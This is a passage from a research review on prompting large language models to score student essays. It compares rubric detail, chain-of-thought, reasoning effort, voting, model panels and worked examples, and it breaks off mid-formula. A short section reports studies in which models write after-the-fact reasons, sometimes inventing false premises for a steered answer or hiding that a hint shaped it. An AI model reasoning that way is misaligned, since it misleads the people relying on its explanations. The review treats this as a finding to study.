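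*Prompt Design for LLM Essay Scoring* (Sanghi, 2026), published in a journal for high-school researchers, tested the claim on the same collection, using 5,099 segments from 500 essays instead of whole essays. A segment might be a claim, a piece of evidence or a conclusion, and human raters had labelled each one ineffective, adequate or effective. Adding the full definitions of the labels to the prompt raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 43.5% to 52.2% but lowered that of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, from 37.6% to 29.8%.

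Both changes reflect how often the models used each label more than how well they told the segments apart. The human raters had labelled 79% of the segments adequate, so a model gains accuracy by choosing that label more often. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by calculating the success rate for each label separately and averaging the three. It barely changed with the rubric, at 0.500 and 0.497 for DeepSeek and 0.447 and 0.450 for Qwen.

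Sanghi then told the models that most segments are adequate, advised them to choose that label when in doubt, and added a few rules for particular kinds of segment. Accuracy rose to 57.6% for DeepSeek and 68.2% for Qwen, still below the 79% from answering "adequate" every time. Balanced accuracy stayed at 0.498 for DeepSeek and fell to 0.409 for Qwen. In a separate test on Qwen, nearly all of the gain in accuracy came from the information about the labels, not from the extra rules.

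### Evidence in favour of elaborate prompts

In their research synthesis, Li and colleagues observed stronger agreement when models had a detailed rubric and examples of student writing, but the studies they compared also differed in their models and essays. A master's thesis, Fink (2025), *Limitations of Using Large Language Models for Automated Essay Scoring*, provides more direct evidence. Fink looked for the essays and collections on which existing methods did badly, then designed prompts to deal with them. The new prompts gave the model richer context, repeated the most important instructions and led it through the grading process. Average QWK rose from 0.53 to 0.60.

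Fink changed several things at once, so the gain can't be attributed to the added context or the repetition alone. The prompts also came from studying earlier failures, like the rewritten rubrics of Harada and colleagues, whereas an official rubric contains no information about a model's mistakes. Although the average improved, Fink warns that rare but serious failures raise concerns about using such a grader in practice.

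An earlier and more elaborate procedure had reported much larger gains. In 2024, Lee, Cai and colleagues, in *Unleashing Large Language Models' Proficiency in Zero-shot Essay Scoring*, introduced a multi-trait method with three stages:

1. ChatGPT condenses the human raters' rubric into four traits and writes scoring criteria for each, on a scale of 0 to 10.
2. The grading model assesses each trait in a separate conversation. It first quotes and comments on relevant passages, then gives a score.
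3. A program averages the four scores, pulls in extreme values and stretches the results over the target scale, so that the lowest essay gets the bottom score and the highest gets the top one.

In all eight combinations of model and essay collection, the method had a higher average QWK than a plain request for a score with reasons. Some of that improvement came from the third stage, which does not involve the prompt. To measure how much, Lee and colleagues also asked for a single overall score from 0 to 10 and stretched it in the same way.

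| Model and collection | Single score | Single score, stretched | Multi-trait method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ASAP | 0.407 | 0.455 | 0.430 |
| ChatGPT, TOEFL11 | 0.275 | 0.463 | 0.526 |
| Mistral 7B, ASAP | 0.483 | 0.522 | 0.550 |
| Mistral 7B, TOEFL11 | 0.375 | 0.496 | 0.587 |
| Llama 2 13B, ASAP | 0.205 | 0.303 | 0.560 |
| Llama 2 13B, TOEFL11 | 0.238 | 0.196 | 0.567 |

Stretching accounts for three quarters of ChatGPT's gain on TOEFL11, and on ASAP ChatGPT did better without the traits. For Llama 2, most of the gain came from the traits. Some sets of single scores varied so little that the program reduced every score in the set to the same value. Lee and colleagues recorded a QWK of zero for those sets, so the values in the middle column may be somewhat too low.

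Stretching the scores also has a drawback for students. It requires a whole batch of essays and assumes that the batch contains work at both ends of the scale. In a class where everyone writes well, the weakest essay would get the lowest possible score even though it is good.

Scoring criteria mattered in this method. When Lee and colleagues kept the trait names but removed the criteria, Llama 2 13B's average QWK on ASAP dropped sharply. Stretching the scores cancels any uniform shift in severity, so the criteria must have done more here than move the average score closer to the human one, though Lee and colleagues raise the possibility that this is the only effect of criteria. Llama 2, a weak model from 2023, may have needed an explanation of "organisation" that later models do not.

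### Ranking essays with and without examples

A measure unaffected by severity can show more directly whether added detail improves a model's judgement. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) uses Kendall's τ, which compares how often the model and the human raters put pairs of essays in the same order with how often they put them in opposite orders. Lowering all of the model's scores by a point does not change τ.

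GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each scored essays answering three ASAP questions, on four or five traits per question, which gave 13 comparisons between a shorter and a longer prompt for each model. Both prompts included the rubric and covered one trait at a time. The longer one added background and three scored essays, one strong, one average and one weak. GPT-4o ranked the essays better with the longer prompt in all 13 comparisons. On word choice for the first question, for example, τ rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Llama's ranking improved significantly in two comparisons, worsened significantly in three and did not change significantly in the other eight.

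The original holistic prompts included between 10 and 18 scored essays as examples. Cutting these to three made GPT-4o's ranking worse on two questions and better on the third. The extra examples may have helped only on the first two because those examples came with explanations of their scores, while the examples for the third did not.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies added different kinds of detail. Yoshida, like Kucia and colleagues, added descriptions of score levels, which may largely repeat what a capable model has already learned. Huynh and colleagues added scored essays, which show how human raters separated one score from the next. A phrase such as "occasional errors" doesn't specify how many errors count as occasional, whereas a scored essay gives the model an example to compare with the essay it is scoring.

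The number of traits per call could matter too. Kucia and colleagues had the model score all the traits of an essay together, so it had to apply some thirty paragraphs of description to each ELLIPSE essay. In one of the tests by Lee and colleagues, Llama 2 13B reached a QWK of 0.306 when it scored all traits in one reply and 0.492 when it scored each in its own conversation. Huynh and colleagues found that separate calls improved the ranking in 11 of 13 comparisons for Llama 3.1 70B. For GPT-4o, six significant differences favoured separate calls and four favoured scoring the traits together. Separate calls might therefore have made the full descriptions more useful on ELLIPSE, but they would not necessarily have prevented the loss of QWK, which came mostly from harsher scores rather than worse ranking.

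Results are also hard to compare because studies handle severity differently. The same rubric can seem to hurt scoring in a study that reports raw QWK but not in one that rescales the scores or measures only their order.

None of these studies tested several paraphrases of each rubric. The full descriptions lowered Llama 3.1 70B's QWK on DREsS by only 0.02, and a different wording of the same short prompt might have changed it by as much. The differences of 0.07 or more on ASAP 2.0 are harder to attribute to the choice of paraphrase, because QWK changed in the same direction for all five models.

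## Reasoning before the score, repeated scoring and several graders

Chain-of-thought, repeated scoring and the use of several graders change the scoring procedure, whereas a rubric changes what the grading prompt tells the model. Researchers first developed chain-of-thought and voting over repeated answers for problems with one correct answer, such as arithmetic, so success there doesn't guarantee that these methods improve essay scoring.

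### Reasons before the score

Written reasons can influence the score only if they come before it. *Exploring LLM Prompting Strategies for Joint Essay Scoring and Feedback Generation* (Stahl, Nehring and colleagues, 2024) compared both orders using Mistral 7B, a small open model, on the eight ASAP essay sets. Average QWK was 0.533 when the model explained its score before giving it and 0.513 when it explained it afterwards. QWK was 0.529 when the model gave only a score, but that prompt contained only the score range, with no rubric. The researchers wrote several prompts for each condition and kept the one that did best on separate essays, so differences this small could come from the wording of the chosen prompts.

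Chain-of-thought clearly harmed scoring by a stronger model. In *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B score 1,500 stories on a scale of 0 to 4. American students in grades 6 to 8 had written the stories in response to a reading passage. The researchers compared a plain request for a score, one with worked examples and one with chain-of-thought. They also rewrote all three prompts using evidence-centered design, a test-development method in which designers state what a score claims about a student and what evidence would support that claim. Each cell gives the QWK with the ordinary prompt and then with the redesigned one.

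| Strategy | Grade 6 | Grade 7 | Grade 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a score | 0.626 → 0.679 | 0.635 → 0.727 | 0.639 → 0.706 |
| With worked examples | 0.700 → 0.814 | 0.691 → 0.845 | 0.710 → 0.886 |
| With chain-of-thought | 0.500 → 0.654 | 0.524 → 0.622 | 0.547 → 0.671 |

Chain-of-thought lowered QWK in every grade, by 0.09 to 0.13 with the ordinary prompts and by 0.03 to 0.11 with the redesigned ones. With the ordinary prompt, the model gave a score of 2 to about 59% of the stories, while human raters gave it to 20%. The rank correlation with the human scores also fell, from 0.730 to 0.607 in grade 7, though some of that drop may be because so many stories were tied on the same score.

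However, asking for reasons is not harmful in itself. The redesigned prompt with worked examples, which did best, tells the model to find evidence in the story, match it to a level of the rubric and explain the match. It also tells the model to check whether something irrelevant, such as length or copying, could account for the evidence. The difference may be whether the prompt specifies what to reason about. But each strategy had only one ordinary and one redesigned version, so the particular wording could also have contributed.

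### Reasoning models

Reasoning models such as GPT-OSS-120B work through a problem before they reply, even if the prompt doesn't ask them to. Xiong and colleagues used this model, so they tested adding written steps to reasoning it already did. But in Stahl and colleagues' experiment, the chain-of-thought was the only reasoning Mistral did.

Frohn (2026), in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy*, cites a 2025 test by Yoshida as a warning that reasoning models can be worse at grading essays. Yoshida scored the TOEFL11 essays with two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and with GPT-4o mini, an older model that does not reason before it replies. Without worked examples, GPT-4o mini reached a QWK of 0.62 to 0.63, depending on the prompt, while the reasoning models reached only 0.44 to 0.46. Asking the models to write their reasons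 before giving a score changed QWK by less than 0.01 for all three.

Both reasoning models often gave a high rating to essays that the experts had rated as medium. On a three-level scale, such leniency greatly lowers agreement with the experts, as it did for Gemini in Yoshida's rubric comparison. The gap may therefore reflect more lenient scoring as much as poorer judgement.

The reasoning models were also less consistent. Yoshida had each model score each of 900 essays 20 times and calculated the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if each essay gets the same score every time. It was about 0.70 for the reasoning models and 0.95 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini ran at temperature 0 and the others at their default settings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

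### More or less reasoning effort

Developers now let users choose how much a model reasons. Frohn, who works at the education nonprofit Khan Academy, tested this setting on 900 conversations about high-school mathematics rather than essays. In each one, an AI assistant asked a student to explain an answer. The conversations averaged only about 20 words. The model judged whether the student had met each of two or three criteria, and Frohn compared its verdicts with the majority verdict of three people. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which equals QWK for yes-or-no verdicts, and the cost of 1,000 calls at March 2026 prices.

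| Model | No or minimal reasoning | Low | Medium | High | Cost per 1,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.743 | 0.742 | $0.27 to $0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.756 | 0.705 | 0.752 | 0.763 | $0.95 to $1.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.701 | 0.760 | 0.759 | 0.763 | $3.22 to $6.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.782 | 0.771 | $0.65 to $2.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not available | 0.794 | 0.788 | 0.793 | $3.88 to $4.13 |

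Across all models, accuracy rose with reasoning effort, but not steadily. GPT-5.4 gained 0.059 from a little reasoning and almost nothing from more. GPT-5.4 Mini lost 0.051 at low effort and recovered at medium. After correction for multiple comparisons, no change between adjacent effort levels was statistically significant. The models also reasoned more than the first column indicates, because the prompt always required a reason of up to 25 words before the verdict.

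The choice of model mattered at least as much as the reasoning setting. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning came within 0.013 of GPT-5.4 at high effort, for less than a twentieth of the price. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort agreed best with the human raters, and more effort brought no gain. A higher setting does not always cost more. Gemini 3 Flash wrote more reasoning at medium effort than at high, so medium cost more.

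Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, also found that the benefit of more reasoning depends on the model. The models judged whether proofs for Olympiad problems were good enough to pass, given a correct solution for comparison. More reasoning improved GPT-OSS-120B's verdicts considerably. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human graders on 84% of 200 proofs at both its default and high reasoning settings, but the high setting cost four times as much ($28.61 instead of $7.07).

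### A study in favour of explicit reasoning

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They tested three small Qwen 3 models, which can run with or without a "thinking" mode. The models had to choose the better of two AI-written answers in RewardBench, a benchmark in which the correct choice is known. Each pair appeared in both orders.

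For the largest of the three models, with 4 billion parameters, thinking raised average accuracy from 79% to 90% and used about 1.8 times as much computing. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead raised accuracy by 4.5 points and used about eight times as much computing.

Thinking also made the model less likely to change its verdict for irrelevant reasons. Jayarao and colleagues added irrelevant cues, such as a claim that 90% of people preferred one of the answers, or made the worse answer longer. Averaged over six such tests, the model kept its verdict 91% of the time with thinking and 85% without. Lengthening the worse answer changed the verdict most often, but thinking still raised consistency on that test from 74% to 83%.

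Most of the gain in accuracy came from two of the benchmark's four categories. Accuracy rose from 77% to 96% on reasoning tasks, which include mathematics and programming, and from 60% to 79% on a set of deliberately difficult comparisons. It rose by only one point on ordinary chat, where the model was already right 95% of the time. On safety questions, accuracy was 95% with a detailed rubric and 88% with thinking. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this difference to the judge having to apply a specific policy.

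Essay scoring resembles the safety questions in that respect. A model can solve a mathematics problem by working through it, but it has to learn where a group of raters draws the line between a 3 and a 4 from the rubric, scored examples or its training. This would explain why reasoning helped so much on RewardBench and not on the TOEFL essays, although the studies also used different models. Reasoning might still help a grader with criteria it can check, such as whether an essay uses its source correctly.

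### Repeated scoring

In repeated scoring, the same model grades the same work several times at a temperature above 0, and a program takes the majority verdict or the average. The cost rises in proportion to the number of gradings.

On the mathematics conversations, taking seven votes instead of one raised kappa by 0.007 to 0.013, depending on the model, and no number of votes that Frohn tried raised it by more than 0.02. For GPT-5.4, low reasoning effort raised kappa more than four times as much as seven votes did and increased the cost by only 23%.

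*On the Consistency of Automatic Scoring with Large Language Models* (Xue, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for short written answers. According to Frohn's summary, the study tested five models from different developers on rubrics with two to four points, and five votes improved QWK by less than 1% over a single call. Jayarao and colleagues found much the same for pairs of answers, where three votes raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about one point.

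Voting removes only the errors that vary from run to run. It makes the model's usual verdict more likely to be the final one, whether that verdict is right or wrong. If a model judges an answer correctly in 60% of runs, the majority of seven independent runs is correct 71% of the time. If it judges an answer correctly in only 40% of runs, the majority is correct 29% of the time.

The same holds for averaged scores. For one essay, let B be the gap between the model's long-run average score and the human score, and V the variance of its scores between runs. The expected squared error of an average of k runs is

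B² + V/k

If the model's average is one point too low and its scores have a standard deviation of half a point, the root mean square error is 1.12 points with one run and 1.02 after averaging seven, and it would not fall below 1 with any number of runs.

Voting could remove only a small part of the error in Frohn's data. The models' agreement with themselves across runs ranged from 0.89 to 0.97, well above their agreement with the human raters, so most of their errors were the same each time. Averaging repeated scores improves consistency more when the grader is noisier. By the standard formula for averaged measurements, the average of eight runs of o3-mini in Yoshida's test would be about as repeatable as a single run of GPT-4o mini, but it would still be too lenient.

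Voting can look far more helpful than it is when the comparison also changes the temperature. With a single call, GPT-5.4 Nano had a kappa of 0.564 at temperature 0 and 0.750 at temperature 1. Seven votes at temperature 1 gave 0.761. Nearly all of the 0.197 gain from one call at temperature 0 to seven votes at temperature 1 therefore came from the temperature. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each did about as well at temperature 0 as at temperature 1, and it is unclear why temperature mattered so much for GPT-5.4 Nano.

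### Panels of different models

Graders that make different mistakes can correct one another in a way that repeated runs of one grader can't. How much they do so depends on how closely their errors are correlated. If k graders are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of c, the expected squared error of their average score is

c + (1 − c)/k

times that of a single grader. With three graders and a correlation of 0.2, the typical error falls by about 32%. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls by only 7%.

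Xue and colleagues got better results from combining five different models than from repeated votes by one, but Frohn reports that average QWK was still no higher than 0.60. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which combining models was not enough to remove bias, but pairing two models with opposite biases improved the results. This is consistent with the formula, since a harsh grader and a lenient one make errors in opposite directions.

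Combining graders with opposite biases does not always improve accuracy, however. For the mathematical proofs, Grayzel deliberately combined a model that gave too much credit with one that gave too little, and added GPT-OSS-120B. On 200 proofs, the majority verdict of the three matched the human decision 85.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-120B alone matched it 87.5% of the time, at less than a fifth of the cost. On the full set of 1,000 proofs, the majority reached 86.3%, and the best single model, this time DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reached 87.3%. These differences could be due to chance, but the panel showed no advantage to justify its higher cost.

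Requiring all three models to agree before a proof passed had a clearer effect. Of the proofs that passed under this rule, human graders had also passed 86%, compared with 74% under majority voting. But the stricter rule also rejected more of the proofs that the humans had passed. It passed 78% of them, while majority voting passed 91%. Overall agreement was nearly the same under both rules, so the choice between them mainly changed how strict the grading was.

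### Specialist graders

A multi-agent system gives each grader a different part of the job. Idowu and Almasoud (2026), in *Specialists or Generalists?*, tested such a system on 450 essays from ASAP 2.0. One call to GPT-5.1 assessed only the content, a second only the structure and a third only the language. A fourth call, the "chairman", received the three reports and set the overall score under two rules. If any of the three specialists gave a 1, the overall score had to be 1, and if any gave a 2, it could be at most 3.

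The researchers compared this system with a single call to the same model. They tested each with and without twelve worked examples, two for each score. The table shows the percentage of essays that received exactly the human score.

| Human score | Essays | One grader, no examples | Specialists, no examples | One grader, with examples | Specialists, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 37% | 57% | 47% | 73% |
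| 2 | 120 | 56% | 60% | 55% | 66% |
| 3 | 168 | 58% | 52% | 54% | 52% |
| 4 | 103 | 43% | 34% | 61% | 57% |
| 5 | 26 | 8% | 12% | 31% | 31% |
| 6 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 33% | 33% |
| **QWK, all essays** | 450 | 0.566 | 0.592 | 0.717 | 0.745 |

With examples, the specialists scored 21 more of the weak essays (1 or 2) correctly than the single grader did, and 7 fewer of the middling ones (3 or 4). The two did equally well on the best essays. Overall, the specialists scored 14 more of the 450 essays correctly but used four times as many calls.

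Idowu and Almasoud attribute the improvement on weak essays to the chairman's rules, and they recommend the system for finding students who need help. But the rules can only lower a score, so they will catch more weak essays almost automatically. This also explains the losses in the middle of the scale. A single grader that scored the three traits in one call, with a program to apply the same rules, might do as well for a quarter of the price. Before using the system to find struggling students, a school would also need to know how many better essays wrongly received a 1 or a 2, which the percentages don't show.

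Evidence from other assignments is mixed too. Idowu and Almasoud cite a two-agent system that did better than a single grader on complex rubrics. They also cite a study of student reflections in which a single grader with worked examples did better, and a study of group problem-solving in which extra agents did not improve accuracy.

### Worked examples in the prompt

In the same experiment, the twelve worked examples raised QWK by about 0.15 for both systems, at least five times as much as the specialists did. Several other essay studies have compared the same model with and without examples.

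| Study | Model | QWK without examples | QWK with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idowu and Almasoud | GPT-5.1, one grader | 0.566 | 0.717 |
| Xiong and colleagues, ordinary prompt | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.633 | 0.700 |
| Xiong and colleagues, redesigned prompt | GPT-OSS-120B | 0.704 | 0.848 |
| Yoshida, score only | o3-mini | 0.440 | 0.539 |
| Yoshida, score only | o4-mini | 0.447 | 0.536 |
| Yoshida, score only | GPT-4o mini | 0.628 | 0.595 |
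| Stahl and colleagues, score then feedback | Mistral 7B | 0.517 | 0.540 |

The figures for Xiong and colleagues are averages over the three grades. In Stahl and colleagues' results, a single worked example raised QWK on seven of the eight essay sets but lowered it from 0.481 to 0.233 on the eighth. Without that set, the average gain would have been about 0.06 instead of 0.02.

GPT-4o mini is the exception in the table. Yoshida picked three examples at random for each essay, so they did not always cover the whole scale. The examples may have helped the two reasoning models mainly by correcting their leniency, and GPT-4o mini was less lenient.

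Xiong and colleagues' rank correlations help to separate such a correction from better judgement. With the ordinary prompts, examples raised QWK by about 0.07 on average but the rank correlation by only 0.03, so most of the gain came from the model using the scale more as the human raters did. With the redesigned prompts, the rank correlation rose by about 0.10, so the model also ordered the stories better. Each example in those prompts came with an analysis of the evidence for its score, whereas an ordinary example has only a text and a score. The redesign may also have led to a better choice of examples, so the gain can't be credited to the analyses alone.

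Examples make every call longer, which is why using seven of them took so much computing in Jayarao and colleagues' test. The extra cost can be much lower for a teacher scoring a whole class. Frohn notes that developers charge less for the opening part of a prompt when it is the same from one call to the next, so putting the rubric and the examples before the essay saves money.

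## Explanations of why elaborate prompts can grade worse

Researchers have proposed several reasons why adding to a grading prompt can make the scores worse, and the remedy depends on which one applies. For example, adding a constant to every score can fix a shift in severity, but it can't restore information that the model lost while reasoning.

### Reasoning narrows the range of possible scores

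Most graders keep only the score that the model assigns the highest probability. A program with access to all the probabilities can instead calculate the mean, by multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results.

Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to two essays, first without written reasoning and then after it:

| Essay | Probability of 3 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 5 | Most likely score | Mean |
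|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no reasoning | 10% | 60% | 30% | 4 | 4.2 |
| B, no reasoning | 30% | 60% | 10% | 4 | 3.8 |
| A, after reasoning | 1% | 98% | 1% | 4 | 4.0 |
| B, after reasoning | 1% | 98% | 1% | 4 | 4.0 |

When the model scores the essays without reasoning first, its mean score is higher for A than for B. Once it has written a paragraph arguing for a 4, it puts almost all the probability on 4, and the difference disappears. A grader that uses only the most likely score loses nothing, because it gives both essays a 4 either way.

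In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared scoring with and without reasoning, using pairs of AI-written answers for which the better answer was known. Four models from 2024 scored the answers from 1 to 9, and the answer with the higher mean score counted as the model's choice. Scoring without reasoning was more accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons. These comparisons are not independent, because they came from only four models, each tested with two scoring formats on the same five sets of questions.

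Reasoning narrowed the distributions. The average standard deviation of GPT-4o's distributions fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 with it when the scale was converted to run from 0 to 1, or from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the nine-point scale. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench when the models scored one answer at a time.

| Model | Most likely score, with reasoning | Most likely score, without | Mean, with reasoning | Mean, without |
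|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |

The narrowing alone doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. GPT-4o's distributions narrowed more than Llama's, but reasoning lowered accuracy with the mean by only 0.6 points for GPT-4o, compared with 6.6 for Llama. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to narrowing only for the smaller models.

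Reasoning also helped when the models had to name the better answer instead of scoring both, in every case except GPT-4o on RewardBench. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) similarly found that most judges became less consistent without reasoning, although a few of the strongest held steady or improved on hard cases. In Frohn's test, the newer GPT-5.4 judged mathematics conversations better with some reasoning, so the 2024 results may not apply to current graders.

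This explanation applies to only some essay studies, because most use the written score and discard the other probabilities. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026) scored essays with probability-weighted means in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, but they did not test the effect of reasoning. Narrowing the probabilities for each essay is also different from score compression, since a model can be certain of each essay's score and still use the whole scale.

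### Added text changes severity but not the ranking

If added text only makes a model harsher or more lenient, QWK should change but the ranking of the essays should not. Llama 3.1 70B's results in the rubric comparison by Kucia and colleagues mostly fit this pattern.

The direction of the shift is hard to predict. Sunkavalli had 11 models score the same Brazilian essays with a holistic rubric and with an analytic one. Changing the rubric made some models harsher and others more lenient, with shifts of up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores. This test measured only severity, so it does not show whether the ranking changed.

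A model can grade more severely without ranking essays less accurately, as a comparison of two model versions in the same study shows. With the same prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays an average of 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 on a 1,000-point scale. QWK fell from 0.36 to 0.25, but the correlation with human scores rose slightly, from 0.51 to 0.53.

More detailed criteria may also fail to improve the ranking because human scores reflect something the criteria leave out. In Rangel and Davalos's study, essay length had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the human scores and 0.42 with the typical model's scores. The correlation with the human scores was still 0.64 after the researchers controlled for the models' scores. The raters may not have rewarded length itself, since longer essays may develop their arguments better. But every model had the official rubric, and a fuller description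 of the same criteria would not necessarily show how much the raters valued development.

A change in severity cannot explain every loss. In the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, chain-of-thought also lowered the rank correlation with human scores.

### Long prompts and competing instructions

A long prompt might weaken a model's attention to any one instruction. The clearest evidence that length alone can hurt performance comes from inputs far longer than a rubric. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) added irrelevant text to multiple-choice problems to extend them to 30,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat the relevant information exactly for 970 of 1,000 problems, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Accuracy fell even when only blank space was added.

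Newer models have a related weakness. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) gave models Olympiad-level mathematics problems surrounded by other material. They wrote up to 74% less reasoning on average for the same problems, and accuracy fell by 9% to 15%, depending on the model. One of the models was GPT-OSS-120B, which several of the essay studies also used.

Prompts with rubrics are much shorter than the prompts in the padding experiment. For Claude, Yoshida's full-rubric prompt and the essay together averaged about a twenty-eighth of that length. A rubric is also relevant to the task, unlike blank space. The rubric comparisons did not isolate the effect of length, which a researcher could do by padding a short grading prompt with irrelevant text until it was as long as the full rubric.

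The number of instructions may matter more than the number of words. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which 20 models had to include between 10 and 500 specified keywords in their writing. The strongest models' compliance stayed high up to a point, then fell sharply.

*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) measured how often models followed each instruction and how often they followed all of them. Both rates fell as the number of instructions grew, but the second fell much more. Some of that gap is arithmetic, because each added instruction is another chance to miss one, even if the model follows each as reliably as before. A model that follows each instruction 97% of the time, independently of the others, follows all of 10 instructions 74% of the time and all of 30 only 40% of the time.

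*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) found that much of the decline comes from particular pairs of conflicting instructions, not from a general tendency to forget. Rewriting the prompt raised the weakest model's compliance by 11 percentage points but barely helped strong models. This suggests checking a grading prompt for contradictions, such as a ban on partial credit alongside a rubric that awards it, before cutting text. However, the experiments measured whether models followed instructions, not whether they judged quality well.

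### Reasons written for a settled score

A model may choose a score before it writes its reasons, so the reasons only justify that score. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested this on tasks other than grading. The researchers could predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it wrote any reasoning. When they altered that activity to push the model towards a wrong answer, it sometimes invented false premises to support that answer.

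If reasoning only justifies a score that is already settled, it leaves the score unchanged. This would explain why reasoning doesn't improve scores, but not why it makes them worse. It fits Yoshida's test, where asking for reasons first hardly changed QWK, but not the larger losses that Xiong and colleagues found.

Written reasoning can also influence the result, and can do harm if it is persuasive but wrong. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), inserting a hint into a model's reasoning changed its answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had models judge answers to factual questions, with and without the reasoning of the model that produced them. Only 23% of the answers were correct. Seeing the reasoning raised the share that Qwen3-8B accepted from 58% to 88%, which made its verdicts less accurate.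 Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more accurate, as the share it accepted fell from 43% to 19%. The judges read another model's reasoning, so these results are only indirect evidence of what a grader's own reasoning might do.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) studied justifications in grading itself, though with summaries instead of essays. Five small open models compared two summaries with the same content. In one test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text and measured how much more often the models then preferred it.

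| Grading procedure | Increase in preference for the padded summary |
|---|---|
| Verdict with a brief explanation | 4 to 11 percentage points |
| Four named criteria | 9 to 14 percentage points |
| Quoted evidence first, then scores based only on that evidence | 0 to 2 percentage points |

Naming the criteria made the models easier to sway with padding, perhaps because they mistook it for completeness. But when there was no padding, models given the criteria correctly judged most equivalent pairs to be ties, while those given the plain prompt almost never did. Tapwal and colleagues describe the criteria condition as structured chain-of-thought, but in the prompt they print, the verdict comes before the explanation. The condition may therefore have tested the effect of listing criteria more than the effect of reasoning.

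The paper also reports that the models largely rewrote their explanations when the labels on the summaries changed, even if the verdict stayed the same. The average distance between the explanations was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures are doubtful because, by the paper's formula, a distance above 0.5 means that the numerical representations of the two texts point in opposing directions, which is unlikely for two explanations of the same verdict. The paper gives no confidence intervals.

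### Splitting one judgement into traits

An analytic rubric requires a grader to score separately several qualities that usually rise and fall together. If the model distinguishes them poorly, its trait scores may be less accurate than a single overall judgement.

Bannò and colleagues tested this with 140 essays, nearly all by Asian learners of English. Eighty people had rated every essay, and the researchers combined the scores of the 12 most consistent raters, correcting for how severely each one scored. They then asked three models to score each trait in a separate call and to give an overall score. The table shows the rank correlation between each kind of score and the human trait scores.

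| Model and score requested | Complexity | Logicality | Willingness to communicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, the trait | 0.848 | 0.810 | 0.340 |
| GPT-4.1, overall | 0.927 | 0.921 | 0.910 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, the trait | 0.753 | 0.769 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, overall | 0.738 | 0.764 | 0.754 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, the trait | 0.814 | 0.824 | 0.554 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, overall | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.724 |

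GPT-4.1's overall score was a better guide to each of the three traits than its score for that trait. For Qwen and Llama, this was true only of willingness to communicate, which is hard to judge from an essay. Individual human raters showed the same pattern as GPT-4.1, but the differences were much smaller.

The human trait scores correlated with the human overall score at 0.976 or higher, so a model could rank essays well on any trait without distinguishing between the traits. Bannò and colleagues so also tested whether the models could identify a writer's relative strengths and weaknesses. GPT-4.1 was slightly better than a single human rater at finding weaknesses and slightly worse at finding strengths. Trait scores can therefore be useful for feedback even if an overall score ranks the essays better.

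Some of the overlap between traits comes from the halo effect, in which a grader's general impression of an essay influences every trait score. Sunkavalli measured this effect as the correlation that remains between a grader's trait scores after accounting for essay quality. For the six cheaper models, scoring each trait in a separate call reduced the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. When models and trained raters scored the same traits on the same English essays, there was no credible evidence that the models had a stronger halo effect than the raters.

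*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two models separated four qualities of a summary about as sharply as experts did. However, it measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which also falls when a model grades one quality more harshly than another. A low value therefore does not prove that the model ranks the summaries differently on each quality.

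None of these results shows that splitting a judgement makes the final score worse. Testing that would require comparing combined trait scores with a direct overall score. Lee and colleagues did this with essays, and after they stretched both kinds of score in the same way, scoring by trait helped in seven of eight comparisons.

### Why equivalent wordings produce different scores

The explanations so far concern additions to a prompt, but a paraphrase can change a score without adding anything. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of this. A language model converts a prompt into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and transforms that list through a series of layers. Let Δh be the difference between the representations of two equivalent prompts, and g the gradient, which measures how quickly the log probability of a given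 answer changes as the representation changes. For small differences,

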